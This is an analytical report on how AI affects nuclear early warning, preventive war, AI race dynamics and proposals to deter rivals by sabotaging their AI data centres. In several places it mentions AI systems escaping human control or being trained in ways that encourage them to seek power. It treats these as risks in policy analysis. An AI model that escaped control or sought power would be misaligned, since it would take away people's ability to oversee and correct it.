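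More information can also make a decision harder. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis and amplify blind spots in human judgement. People may also trust a system too much. If a false alarm occurs on 1 day in 10,000 and officers accept 1 in 100 of these alarms as real, the chance that they wrongly report an attack is about 0.04 percent a year. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer but officers come to accept 1 in 10 of them, the yearly risk is the same.

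Governments could test which effect is larger by replaying stored sensor data from past false alarms and missile tests, keeping some cases out of the software's training. They could also have specialists try to fool the software, and check whether it makes the same mistake with several sensors at once. Replays would cover only errors that have already happened, and no recording of a large nuclear attack exists. Waiting for real experience would take too long. To be 95 percent confident that false alarms occur on fewer than 1 day in 10,000, a state would need about 30,000 days without one, or 82 years.

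Trials with warning officers would show much sooner whether AI makes warning safer. Some crews could work with AI advice and others without it, and both groups would face a mix of simulated attacks and false alarms without being told which were which. AI would be making warning safer if the crews using it accepted fewer false alarms, missed no more attacks, and still rejected advice that the software gave with high confidence but got wrong. The trials would need to simulate crises as well as quiet days, because a crew that expects an attack is more likely to believe a false alarm.

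## When an expected lead in AI becomes a reason for war

Secure missiles and reliable sensors remove most of the reasons for a preemptive attack. A state that has both may feel safe now but still consider a preventive attack if it expects a rival's AI to give that rival an advantage within five years. Powell traced wars of this kind to a commitment problem. A rising state would gladly make concessions for peace now, but it cannot credibly promise to stay generous once it is strong, so the declining state may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

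### Why a rising state's promises fail

In each period, a declining state A and a rising state B divide something worth 1, such as the revenue of a disputed province. B proposes a division, and A either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes the whole revenue in every period from then on, and fighting causes A a one-time loss of *c*. A's chance of winning is *q* if it fights now and *q* − Δ if it fights later. A gives each period δ times the weight of the one before, so a revenue of 1 in every period is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ) to A.

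If A fights now, it can expect

*q*/(1 − δ) − *c*

If A waits, B can give it at most the whole revenue of this period, worth 1. From the next period on, B will offer only just enough to keep A from fighting, because nothing compels it to offer more. A's future is then worth what a war would bring it at its reduced strength. Peace can therefore give A at most

1 + δ[(*q* − Δ)/(1 − δ) − *c*]

A attacks if the first amount is greater than the second. Subtracting and rearranging gives the condition for war:

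δΔ/(1 − δ) > 1 − *q* + *c*(1 − δ)

The left side is what A loses by letting its strength decline. On the right, 1 − *q* is the most that B can give A this period beyond what A's strength would earn anyway, and *c*(1 − δ) is what A saves by delaying the cost of war for one period.

If *q* is 0.5, δ is 0.9 and *c* is 2, the right side is 0.7 and the left side is 9Δ. A fall of 0.08 in A's chance of winning, from 50 to 42 percent, is enough to cause war, even if B offers A everything this period. A permanent equal split would be worth 5 to A, compared with 3 from fighting, and would also spare B a war. B can offer that split today, but A knows that B will have no reason to honour it later.

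The speed of the decline matters more than its size. If A's chance of winning falls by 30 percentage points over ten periods, B can compensate A for each 3-point drop as it happens. The same fall over two periods leads to war. In this model, a lead in AI that opens within a year or two is therefore more dangerous than decades of faster economic growth.

### How the prospect of total war changes the calculation

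The cost *c* depends on what A expects B to do after the attack. If A thinks B will seek terms after a week, *c* may be as low as 2. If A expects B to fight until one of them collapses, *c* might be 50. The right side of the condition is then 5.5, and the left side cannot exceed 4.5 even if A's chance of winning is about to fall to zero, so A does not attack. The expectation of total war therefore restrains a preventive attack without making B's promises any more reliable.

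Between these extremes, A's choice depends on what it thinks B would do to a weak neighbour. The condition above assumes that B could eventually make peace as bad for A as war. If B would leave A alone once it had the province, peace could never be worth less than zero to A, and the prospect of a much less destructive war would be enough to deter A.

| Cost of war to A (*c*) | Smallest fall that leads to war if B would take only the province | Smallest fall that leads to war if B could make peace as bad as war |
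|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 10 | No fall is enough | 0.17 |
| 30 | No fall is enough | 0.39 |
| 50 | No fall is enough | No fall is enough |

A state that fears a rival's superintelligence is in the last column, or beyond it. If A's leaders believe B will soon have a decisive strategic advantage, they may fear something worse than losing a province, such as permanent foreign rule. Let *M* be A's loss from such a defeat, and assume a war would at least wreck B's AI programme, whoever won. With *c* at 50, fighting now is worth 5 − 50, or −45. Waiting is worth 1 − 0.9*M*, so A attacks if *M* is more than about 51. A government would therefore choose total war even if it thought defeat by AI was only slightly worse.

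Doubt makes A much more cautious. If A sees only a 1 in 10 chance that B will achieve such dominance, *M* would have to exceed about 511, more than ten times the cost of total war, before A attacked. If B's dominance is certain but A would still face it after losing the war, *M* would have to exceed about 102. The threat of total war is weakest against leaders who feel sure both that a rival's AI will let it dominate them and that an attack would prevent this.

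### How likely a preventive war over AI is

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked whether states might go to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI). They set out the political variables that create pressure for preventive war and applied them to three scenarios. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and thought a state somewhat more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

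Powell's condition suggests a reason for that difference. With *c* at 2, a state that has a 90 percent chance of winning will fight if it expects that chance to fall by about 3 percentage points, while a state with a 40 percent chance will fight only if it expects a fall of about 9. A very strong state could take nearly everything by force, so its rival has little extra to offer it for staying peaceful. But such a state may still hold back, as the United States did during its nuclear monopoly.

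Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that either the United States or China would start such a war. Leaders with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state. They also find it hard to imagine either country going to war over activity that looks harmless, citing Burdette and Demelash among others. A RAND researcher adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that governments would have no obvious threshold for deciding when to attack.

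Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to be less passive, arguing in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state would see a rival's bid for AI dominance as a threat to its security and would sabotage it. This does not necessarily contradict Burdette and Demelash, since sabotage need not lead to war. According to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence increases the risks of great-power war and loss of control so much that mutual restraint is the only sound strategy.

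Much of this disagreement is about what leaders will believe. The newsletter Import AI summarised the RAND study as finding that the AI race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. The reassuring argument about science fiction is already weakening. Rendall and colleagues themselves quote President Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins, and a 2024 recommendation that Congress set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. They also think a government might risk nuclear war, as Kennedy did over Cuba, if it saw clear evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. David Frelinger and Karl Mueller warn in RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026) that treating the competition as winner-takes-all creates fears that make states unpredictable, whatever AGI turns out to do.

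Chinese beliefs matter just as much, and Rendall and colleagues do not think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet. If that is right, an American preventive attack would have less to prevent. But the two countries could also go to war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A government that feared falling behind in AI would have another reason to take risks in a crisis there.

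Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a game in which people play government leaders and company executives as AI advances. Players who think their government is falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the front-runner from deploying a transformative system. These results probably overstate the danger, because the game assumes that AI will become very powerful, while real leaders would have to decide whether to believe it.

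Researchers are now studying more closely when that choice becomes attractive. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game in which teams can use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's progress. Its designers want to learn how beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks that players accept. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, has urged the US government to run its own exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China's development of advanced AI (CNAS 2026).

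### Whether the wait is more dangerous than the arrival

In her chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the danger is greatest in the years before AGI arrives. During this "pre-AGI zone", governments suspect that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got, what they intend, or what they would fight over. Kreps draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. States that cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones assume the worst, and some may decide to strike before they fall behind. She compares the pre-AGI zone to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

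This is why Kreps favours fast, fairly open development. She also expects AGI to help keep the peace. A government could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or new sanctions. Rivals would keep their own systems but could agree on common ways of testing them, which might bring their forecasts closer together. Even partial agreement about a move's consequences could prevent some misjudgements.

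Miles Brundage, in the same collection, sees speed itself as the problem, because companies and countries in a hurry neglect safety. He notes that the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Even if each government were well informed about its rival's progress, a fast race could still lead to an accident or a theft that started a crisis.

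Powell's model raises another problem with openness, which can correct a mistaken belief that a rival is about to pull ahead but only confirms a true one. Speed makes matters worse because the shift in power happens over fewer periods. In the earlier example, a 30-point fall was harmless over ten periods but led to war over two. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, but Rendall and colleagues report that many experts now expect it within a decade. The ambiguous period may therefore be shorter than she feared, even if nobody tries to shorten it, and the shift at the end of it may be more sudden. Her remedy of openness suits a world in which neither side is close to a decisive lead and both have exaggerated fears.

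### A catastrophe that would strike both sides

In Powell's model, A fears only B's success. In an AI race, both sides also have reason to fear failure, since either might lose control of a system powerful enough to ruin them both. Fear of nuclear war slows a state that is thinking of attack, but David Tan concludes in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the shared danger in an AI race is likely to speed both sides up.

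Tan considers two states, either of which can deploy AGI first. The prize is worth *V*, and the chance that the system is safe is *π*. An unsafe system reduces each state's payoff by *D*, whichever built it, and deployment reduces the first mover's payoff by *I*. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs to the first mover and the loser are as follows.

Going first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

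Letting the rival go first: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both lines and cancels, so going first is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*π*, however large *D* is. The table uses *V* = 100, *π* = 0.8 and *I* = 10.

| Cost of catastrophe to each state (*D*) | Value of going first | Value of letting the rival go first | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
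| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 70 |
| 10,000 | −1,930 | −2,000 | 70 |

If neither state deployed, each would get zero, so both expect to end up worse off by racing, even though racing is rational for each. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". It runs from 12.5 to 262.5 when *D* is 1,000 and extends to 2,512.5 when *D* is 10,000, so a more dangerous technology leads states to race in more situations where both expect to lose by it.

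Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that holds back avoids war as long as its rival does too. The harm from a catastrophe therefore no longer cancels out. If *π* is instead the chance that a first strike destroys all the rival's weapons, the prize needed to justify the strike rises from 262.5 when *D* is 1,000 to 2,512.5 when *D* is 10,000.

The result gets worse if each side thinks it is more careful than the other. Suppose A believes its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and B's only 70 percent. In A's view, going first then also cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which is worth 100 when *D* is 1,000 and 1,000 when it is 10,000. A would deploy even if the prize were worthless, and the more it feared a catastrophe, the more it would hurry. B may reason the same way about A. Tan therefore doubts that a limited AI disaster would frighten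 states into stopping, unless it also led them to change what the winner gains or the penalties a reckless developer faces.

Tan's analysis also suggests a limit to Kreps's case for openness. Reliable information about a rival can calm both sides while neither is close to deploying, but a state that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

### Games in which fear produces restraint

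Other models of the same race have more hopeful results. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, models two states that each choose whether to accelerate. They weigh the advantage of being first against risks including loss of control of AGI, its misuse to create weapons of mass destruction, and a great-power war. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state races whatever the other does. By Tan's account of the model, the dilemma becomes a coordination game when the harm from an unsafe AGI outweighs the advantage of being first, and each state then prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other.

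Roussel and colleagues examine a moratorium on superintelligence in more detail. In their model, each of two states either races ahead or pauses to make its system as safe as possible. A winner that raced causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, while a winner that paused never does. A safe victory is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to each state. In the harshest version, a state gets nothing if its rival wins safely.

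A state improves its chances of winning by racing while its rival pauses. If the two are equally capable and a small lead matters a great deal, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 82 percent under the paper's formulas.

| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Both race | Pause while the rival races | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Both race |
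| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Both pause |

The dividing lines are at about 1.6 and 8.9. A state races below the lower line even if it is certain that its rival has paused, and pauses above the higher line even if its rival races. Both lines fall if second place is less of a disaster, to about 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser keeps 30 percent of the prize. They also fall if a lead is a weaker predictor of who will win, because a state then gains less by cutting corners.

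An unequal race can be unstable in another way. If the leader would win 90 percent of the time and *C* is 2, the leader does best to pause. But the laggard then races, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent. Burdette and Demelash worry most about a leader with a monopoly to protect, whereas here the weaker state is reckless. The two findings are compatible, because a laggard can cut corners on safety far more easily than it can win a war.

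Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, which would make a moratorium more attractive. They cite opinion polls, the safety institutes that governments have founded, and the earlier Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries acknowledged catastrophic risks from AI. This evidence is thin, because most of it comes from 2023 and 2024, and Rendall and colleagues describe a later American administration determined to remove regulatory barriers to winning the race. Roussel and colleagues also accept that there seems to be little room for a moratorium now.

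The model also favors the moratorium by assuming that states that pause keep their chance of the full prize and lose nothing by the delay. In practice, a pause might last many years, and leaders who expect to be out of office by then may give the eventual prize little weight.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that accumulating risks from misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI could give rivals reason to cooperate. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) calls mutual restraint the rational choice for each state.

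### Why the models give opposite answers

The most important difference is whether a state's own restraint makes a catastrophe less likely. In Tan's basic model it does not, because the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. In the moratorium model, pausing cuts the risk from about 12 percent to zero if the rival has also paused, but only from 15 percent to about 12 if the rival is racing. A state must therefore fear catastrophe much more to pause alone.

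Tan attributes his difference from Abraham, Kavner and Moon to timing. They study states that have yet to decide whether to race, while he studies states that are already racing and take each other's acceleration as given. Tan's example can be changed slightly so that a state that waits sees a chance *r* that its rival will deploy, and expects zero if the rival also waits. When *D* is 1,000, waiting is then worth −200*r* and going first is still worth −130, so the state deploys only if *r* is above 65 percent. When *D* is 10,000, it deploys only if *r* is above 96.5 percent. The severity of a catastrophe therefore has a large effect on a state's decision if it has some doubt that its rival will go ahead, but no effect if it is certain.

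The same limit applies to a threat of total war. If war would follow whichever state deployed first, and would hurt both equally, its harm would cancel out just as the harm from the AI catastrophe does. The threat can slow a race only by making each state less sure that the other will go ahead. In the example with *D* at 1,000, both would wait if the threat lowered *r* from 90 to 50 percent.

Neither Tan nor Roussel and colleagues let a state attack its rival instead of racing it. If states have that option, fear of an AI catastrophe can lead to war. In Tan's example, a state that lets its rival deploy expects to lose 200 when *D* is 1,000. If it would lose 500 in a total war that was certain to stop the deployment, it does better to stay at peace. When *D* is 10,000, it expects to lose 2,000 by waiting, so it does better to attack. The same fear that makes a moratorium attractive to two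 cautious states could therefore lead one of them to attack if the other refused to join.

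## Threats to sabotage or bomb AI data centres

A state that wants to stop a rival's AI project can start with measures short of an invasion or a nuclear strike. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), an arrangement in which threats of sabotage would keep any state from seizing a decisive lead.

### How MAIM would work

The proposal is based on two dangers. A state that builds superintelligence could dominate everyone else if it keeps control of it, and would endanger everyone if it loses control. In either case, other states have reason to wreck the project before it succeeds, so a government that foresees this should not start one.

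The trigger is a bid for dominance, most clearly an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call this the most plausible path to AI dominance and argue that a country only a few months ahead could use it to leave its rivals far behind.

The threatened response would escalate in steps. States would spy on one another's projects and might then covertly sabotage one, for example by degrading a training run so that the model performs badly. The more severe steps are open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with a mild step gives the rival a chance to stop and lets the attacker find out whether that step is enough.

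Several measures would make these threats less dangerous. Governments could tell each other which projects they would attack, build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill few civilians, and accept inspections. They could also avoid protecting their data centres too well, because a frightened rival that could not sabotage a project would have to either accept it or start a larger war. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM could hold for some years, until states find something more stable.

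### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) imitates Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear rivals both have a second-strike capability. Nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, whereas sabotage must succeed before the rival's project does. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable and find each missing or doubtful in MAIM.

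| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off the response | A nuclear attack | A judgement that a project has become too dangerous |
| Whether rivals can see the trigger | Usually, with satellites and radar | Only in part, because much progress is in software |
| Whether the culprit is clear | Usually | Often not |
| Whether the means to respond survive | Very likely | Unknown |
| Whether the response works | Very likely | Sabotage may fail, or the owner may rebuild |
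| Whether the technology could escape control | Weapons do not launch themselves | An advanced AI system might act on its own |
| Whether both sides know the rules | Yes | Not yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard, because MAIM does not rely on retaliation. It also works without identifying the attacker, since a ruined training run sets its owner back equally whoever ruined it. This is a good answer for the simple threat to stop a project, but a weaker one for the escalation ladder. The ladder's lower steps should also warn the rival that a particular government is alarmed and may go further, which an anonymous attack cannot do.

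MAIM's proponents describe it as preemption and compare it to the American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. In this report's terms, such attacks are preventive. The comparison also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is that the United States and China can retaliate with nuclear weapons and Iran could not. Michael Mazarr of RAND objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. Cold War peace rested on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

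### Knowing when to act

In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to advanced AI, sets out a checklist for deterrence. A rival should be unable to do what is forbidden without crossing the red line, and other states must be able to monitor that line. He doubts that a red line at fully automated AI research would meet either test. AI takes over research gradually, and a model built to write better software will also be better at building AI. If better tools made research 5 percent faster each month, it would run at more than three times its original speed after two years, but no single month would stand out as the time to strike.

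Even developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and a foreign government has to judge it from outside. Developers can also extend a model's abilities after training. Moving the red line earlier would leave more time to react, but it would also forbid much ordinary AI development. Abecassis still prefers an earlier line, and suggests basing it on chip production or on how much computing power a state gathers in its data centres.

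Chips and buildings are easier to count, but Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that they may be a poor guide to progress. A better algorithm can greatly reduce the number of chips needed. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had cost far less to develop than its American rivals. Conversely, a state stockpiling chips for a national cloud service may look as if it is racing to superintelligence.

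Such errors could lead to attacks on harmless projects. Suppose there are 100 large AI projects, of which five are real bids for dominance. If analysts recognise 90 percent of the real bids and wrongly suspect 10 percent of the other projects, they will flag 4.5 real bids and 9.5 harmless projects on average. About two out of three attacks based on these reports would hit harmless projects.

Each side also knows that the other is making these judgements. A government may strike first if it expects an attack from a rival that believes the government is close to superintelligence. Arnold calls this a preemptive spiral, and it closely resembles Schelling's example of the burglar and the householder. Closer spying could ease these fears, but spies with enough access to follow a project may also be able to steal it, so its owner has reason to keep them out.

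Writers also disagree about how much time a state would have to act. If intelligence services need three months to confirm that a recursion has begun and the government needs another month to strike, a recursion that takes a year leaves eight months to spare. One that takes six weeks would be over before the services had confirmed it. Abecassis takes seriously the possibility that a recursion could be very fast, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it taking months to years. Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state that finished its recursion before being attacked could then prevent the attack, which gives states a reason to race even harder.

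Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has tested this threat by shutting down the power grid. Governments could likewise begin with a vague warning about AI and clarify it through regular talks. But a dangerous step in AI development could be harder to detect than a national blackout, since few outsiders would notice when a laboratory's last human researchers stopped making the important decisions.

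MAIM's proponents are more convincing when they say that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Critics fear that a policy of sabotage would lead states to order attacks on the basis of ambiguous reports. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Inspections would reduce these errors. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them, but Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A state could avoid this problem only by threatening something other than the hidden project, which would be ordinary coercion. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) presents a more hopeful view, in which states could deliberately increase visibility and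 the ability to sabotage until the arrangement became stable.

### What a strike would destroy

A planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi shows how much a single target can hold. According to NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears*, the first phase, known as Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion cluster that will draw 1 gigawatt of power. The original plan was for 5 gigawatts on a 10-square-mile site. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that such data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be easily placed underground.

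Chips, electrical equipment and grid connections would take longer to replace than the money. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026. At that rate, $30 billion is about seven weeks of spending. The head of a company that works with Amazon told Haranas that computing capacity was already scarce.

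Much of an AI project would survive the loss of a data centre. A trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, which its owner can copy to another site. Developers save a model repeatedly during training, so they can return to the last good version. The algorithms would survive in code and in the knowledge of the staff, unless the attacker also killed the staff, as Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists in 2025, in which case the code would remain.

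The delay then depends on how much computing power the attack destroys and how long it takes to replace. Suppose progress is proportional to compute and any site can take over another's work. If an attack destroys a share *f* of the project's compute, and replacing it takes *R* months, the attack delays the project by *f* × *R* months.

| Share of compute destroyed | Time to replace it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
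| 10% | 12 months | 1.2 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 12 months | 10.8 months |
| 90% | 24 months | 21.6 months |

Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. On these assumptions, an attacker would have to destroy half a project's compute to erase a lead of that size. The loss would be greater if the destroyed site was the only one large enough for a particular training run, and smaller if the owner could borrow chips from other uses.

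The location of compute matters as much as the amount. An attacker could knock out most of a 5-gigawatt campus by hitting one area. If the same capacity were spread over 25 sites of 200 megawatts each, the attacker would have to destroy 23 of them to knock out at least 90 percent. Mazarr and his colleagues think the United States and China would face hundreds of AI-related targets, and that neither could hit them all without using nuclear weapons.

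Better algorithms would also reduce the effect of an attack over time. *Against racing to AGI* argues that sabotage can slow AI but is unlikely to stop it permanently, because research on algorithms and chips does not depend on a few large sites. If the compute needed for a given result halved every year, a state that had lost 90 percent of its compute could match its old results in a little over three years without rebuilding anything.

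A worried state might gain more by stealing a rival's model than by bombing the data centre where the rival trained it. A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's essay counts theft as a form of maiming, because it narrows the gap between the two sides. But theft would also leave both sides with a dangerous system, so it wouldn't help a government that fears loss of control.

### The attacks in the Gulf

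On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone landed close enough to an AWS site in Bahrain to damage it. The Uptime Institute, which specialises in data centres, judged this to be the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

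The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres damaged buildings and power supplies, and water from fire-fighting caused further damage. AWS divides each region into at least three separate zones so that the region can survive the loss of one. The attack shut down two of the three zones in the UAE. Several large banks, payment firms and a ride-hailing service reported disruption. According to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), the effects stayed local, unlike those of earlier AWS software failures that had spread around the world. AP also notes that the zones in a region lie within 100 kilometres of one another. This keeps the links between them fast but makes them easier to attack together.

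Two days after the strikes, AWS reported progress with repairs in the UAE, but Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* later described repairs that would take months. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed and the whole region went offline. According to Markovic (2026) in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, AWS announced on 15 September that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. It gave no date for restoring either region and said its next update on Bahrain would come in early 2027.

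A year is therefore a plausible guess for the replacement time in the table above, at least while a war continues. Iran said on 21 July that it had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Altawell (2026), in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, notes that nobody had independently verified this. But the fighting had resumed despite a memorandum signed in June to end the war, and few companies would rush to install expensive equipment at a site that might be hit again.

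Most AWS customers in the two regions lost much less than AWS did. They restored backups or copied whatever data they could still reach, and moved to other regions. An AI company with copies of its weights elsewhere could do the same if it found enough spare chips. The attacks hit general cloud centres, so they do not show how long replacing a large AI training cluster would take.

The attacks also affected plans for new data centres. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target and released a video of what they said was its site. Work on the first phase continued, but The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the government was quietly revising the rest of the project. According to NDTV Profit, the plan was likely to change from one campus to a network of sites around the country. Officials were considering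 missile interceptors, jamming equipment and blast-resistant concrete, and might put the most sensitive facilities underground or inside mountains. Commercial doubts may have grown too. In September, Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that OpenAI had still not signed a lease for its planned fifth of the campus.

This is a problem for MAIM, which requires states to leave their data centres exposed, because real attacks gave the UAE a strong reason to protect its own. Some of MAIM's critics would encourage such protection. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, and Mazarr lists dispersal, concealment and active defence among the ways to do so. Resilience makes the industry a less tempting target. But if a rival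 believes the industry is about to give its owner complete dominance, resilience also means that only a very large attack could stop it.

### Whether the threat would stop a race

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that the threat of sabotage gives a rival any reason to stop. A rival that stops gives up the same AI project it would lose in an attack, so it may as well carry on and hope that the attack never comes.

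The argument is nearly right, but a state that stops racing saves the money it would have spent. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the rival and the project costs 10. If sabotage succeeds with probability *s*, racing is worth 100(1 − *s*) − 10. The rival gives up only if it thinks sabotage is more than 90 percent likely to succeed. If sabotage would only delay the project, reducing its value to 80, the rival still gains by racing even when sabotage is certain.

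Abecassis expects delay to be the usual result. In exercises where players acted for the American and Chinese governments, he often saw each side sabotage the other's projects, but he never saw even physical strikes halt AI development. He concludes that MAIM would have to rely on deterrence by punishment, with attacks on targets unrelated to AI. In the example, a guaranteed punishment worth 50 lowers the required chance of successful sabotage from 90 to 40 percent. Such punishment also brings a dispute over a data centre much closer to ordinary war.

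Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. If the extra protection raised the project's cost from 10 to 40, a 60 percent chance of successful sabotage would be enough to make the project not worth starting. They also think threatening only the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, could steer the rival towards safer ones. If the rival hardened its data centres and refused to negotiate, other governments would know what it intended.

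Even a delay could be valuable if governments used the time to make AI safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this in *Against racing to AGI*, but point out that states in a tense standoff might train AI systems to prevail over a powerful enemy, which could encourage those systems to seek power. They are unsure whether deterrence would reduce the danger overall.

### When fear of total war protects the data centre

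Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem is that a nuclear-armed state can deter sabotage. They read the 2018 American nuclear policy as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on a data centre in the United States would be even riskier. If China's leaders feared nuclear war more than American dominance, they would not strike, and American leaders would have little reason to slow AI development.

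Suppose a state expects to lose 100 units if it lets its rival's project continue, and 1,000 units in a total war. An attack is then worthwhile if it is more than ten times as likely to stop the project as to lead to total war. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Attack | Chance of stopping the project | Chance of total war | Expected benefit | Expected loss from war | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
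| Covert sabotage | 5% | 0.1% | 5 | 1 | Yes |
| Open cyberattack | 20% | 1% | 20 | 10 | Yes |
| Missile strike | 60% | 20% | 60 | 200 | No |

The rival can believe the threats that are least likely to stop it, but not the missile threat, which probably would. The missile threat becomes believable only if the attacking state expects to lose more than about 333 units by letting the project continue, a third of what it would lose in a total war. Leaders might well expect a loss that large if they were sure that a rival was about to dominate them permanently, but they would not if they thought of AI as one important technology among several.

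Better computer security would widen this gap. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that AI could find and repair weaknesses in a project's own software. If the cyberattack's chance of success fell from 20 to 5 percent, the attack would no longer be worth the risk of war, and covert sabotage might become almost useless too. The only threat left would be the missile strike, which the rival does not believe would happen.

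The target's own threat is also weak, because a promise of total war in return for a damaged cluster is not believable by the test of renegotiation. A government that had lost a data centre would still have its cities, its army and most of its economy, so it would have strong reason to settle instead of fighting to the end. The cluster's protection comes from the chance that a smaller exchange would escalate, and that chance is lower for a cyberattack than for a missile.

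MAIM can prevent both the race and the war only if the rival stops its project before anyone attacks. The rival must therefore believe that the other side considers the project almost as dangerous as a war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to come to see superintelligence this way, and they argue that a bid for dominance could count as an act of war. They may be right, but this change in opinion would make an attack easier to justify without making nuclear retaliation less likely, and they do not explain how an attacker would manage that risk.

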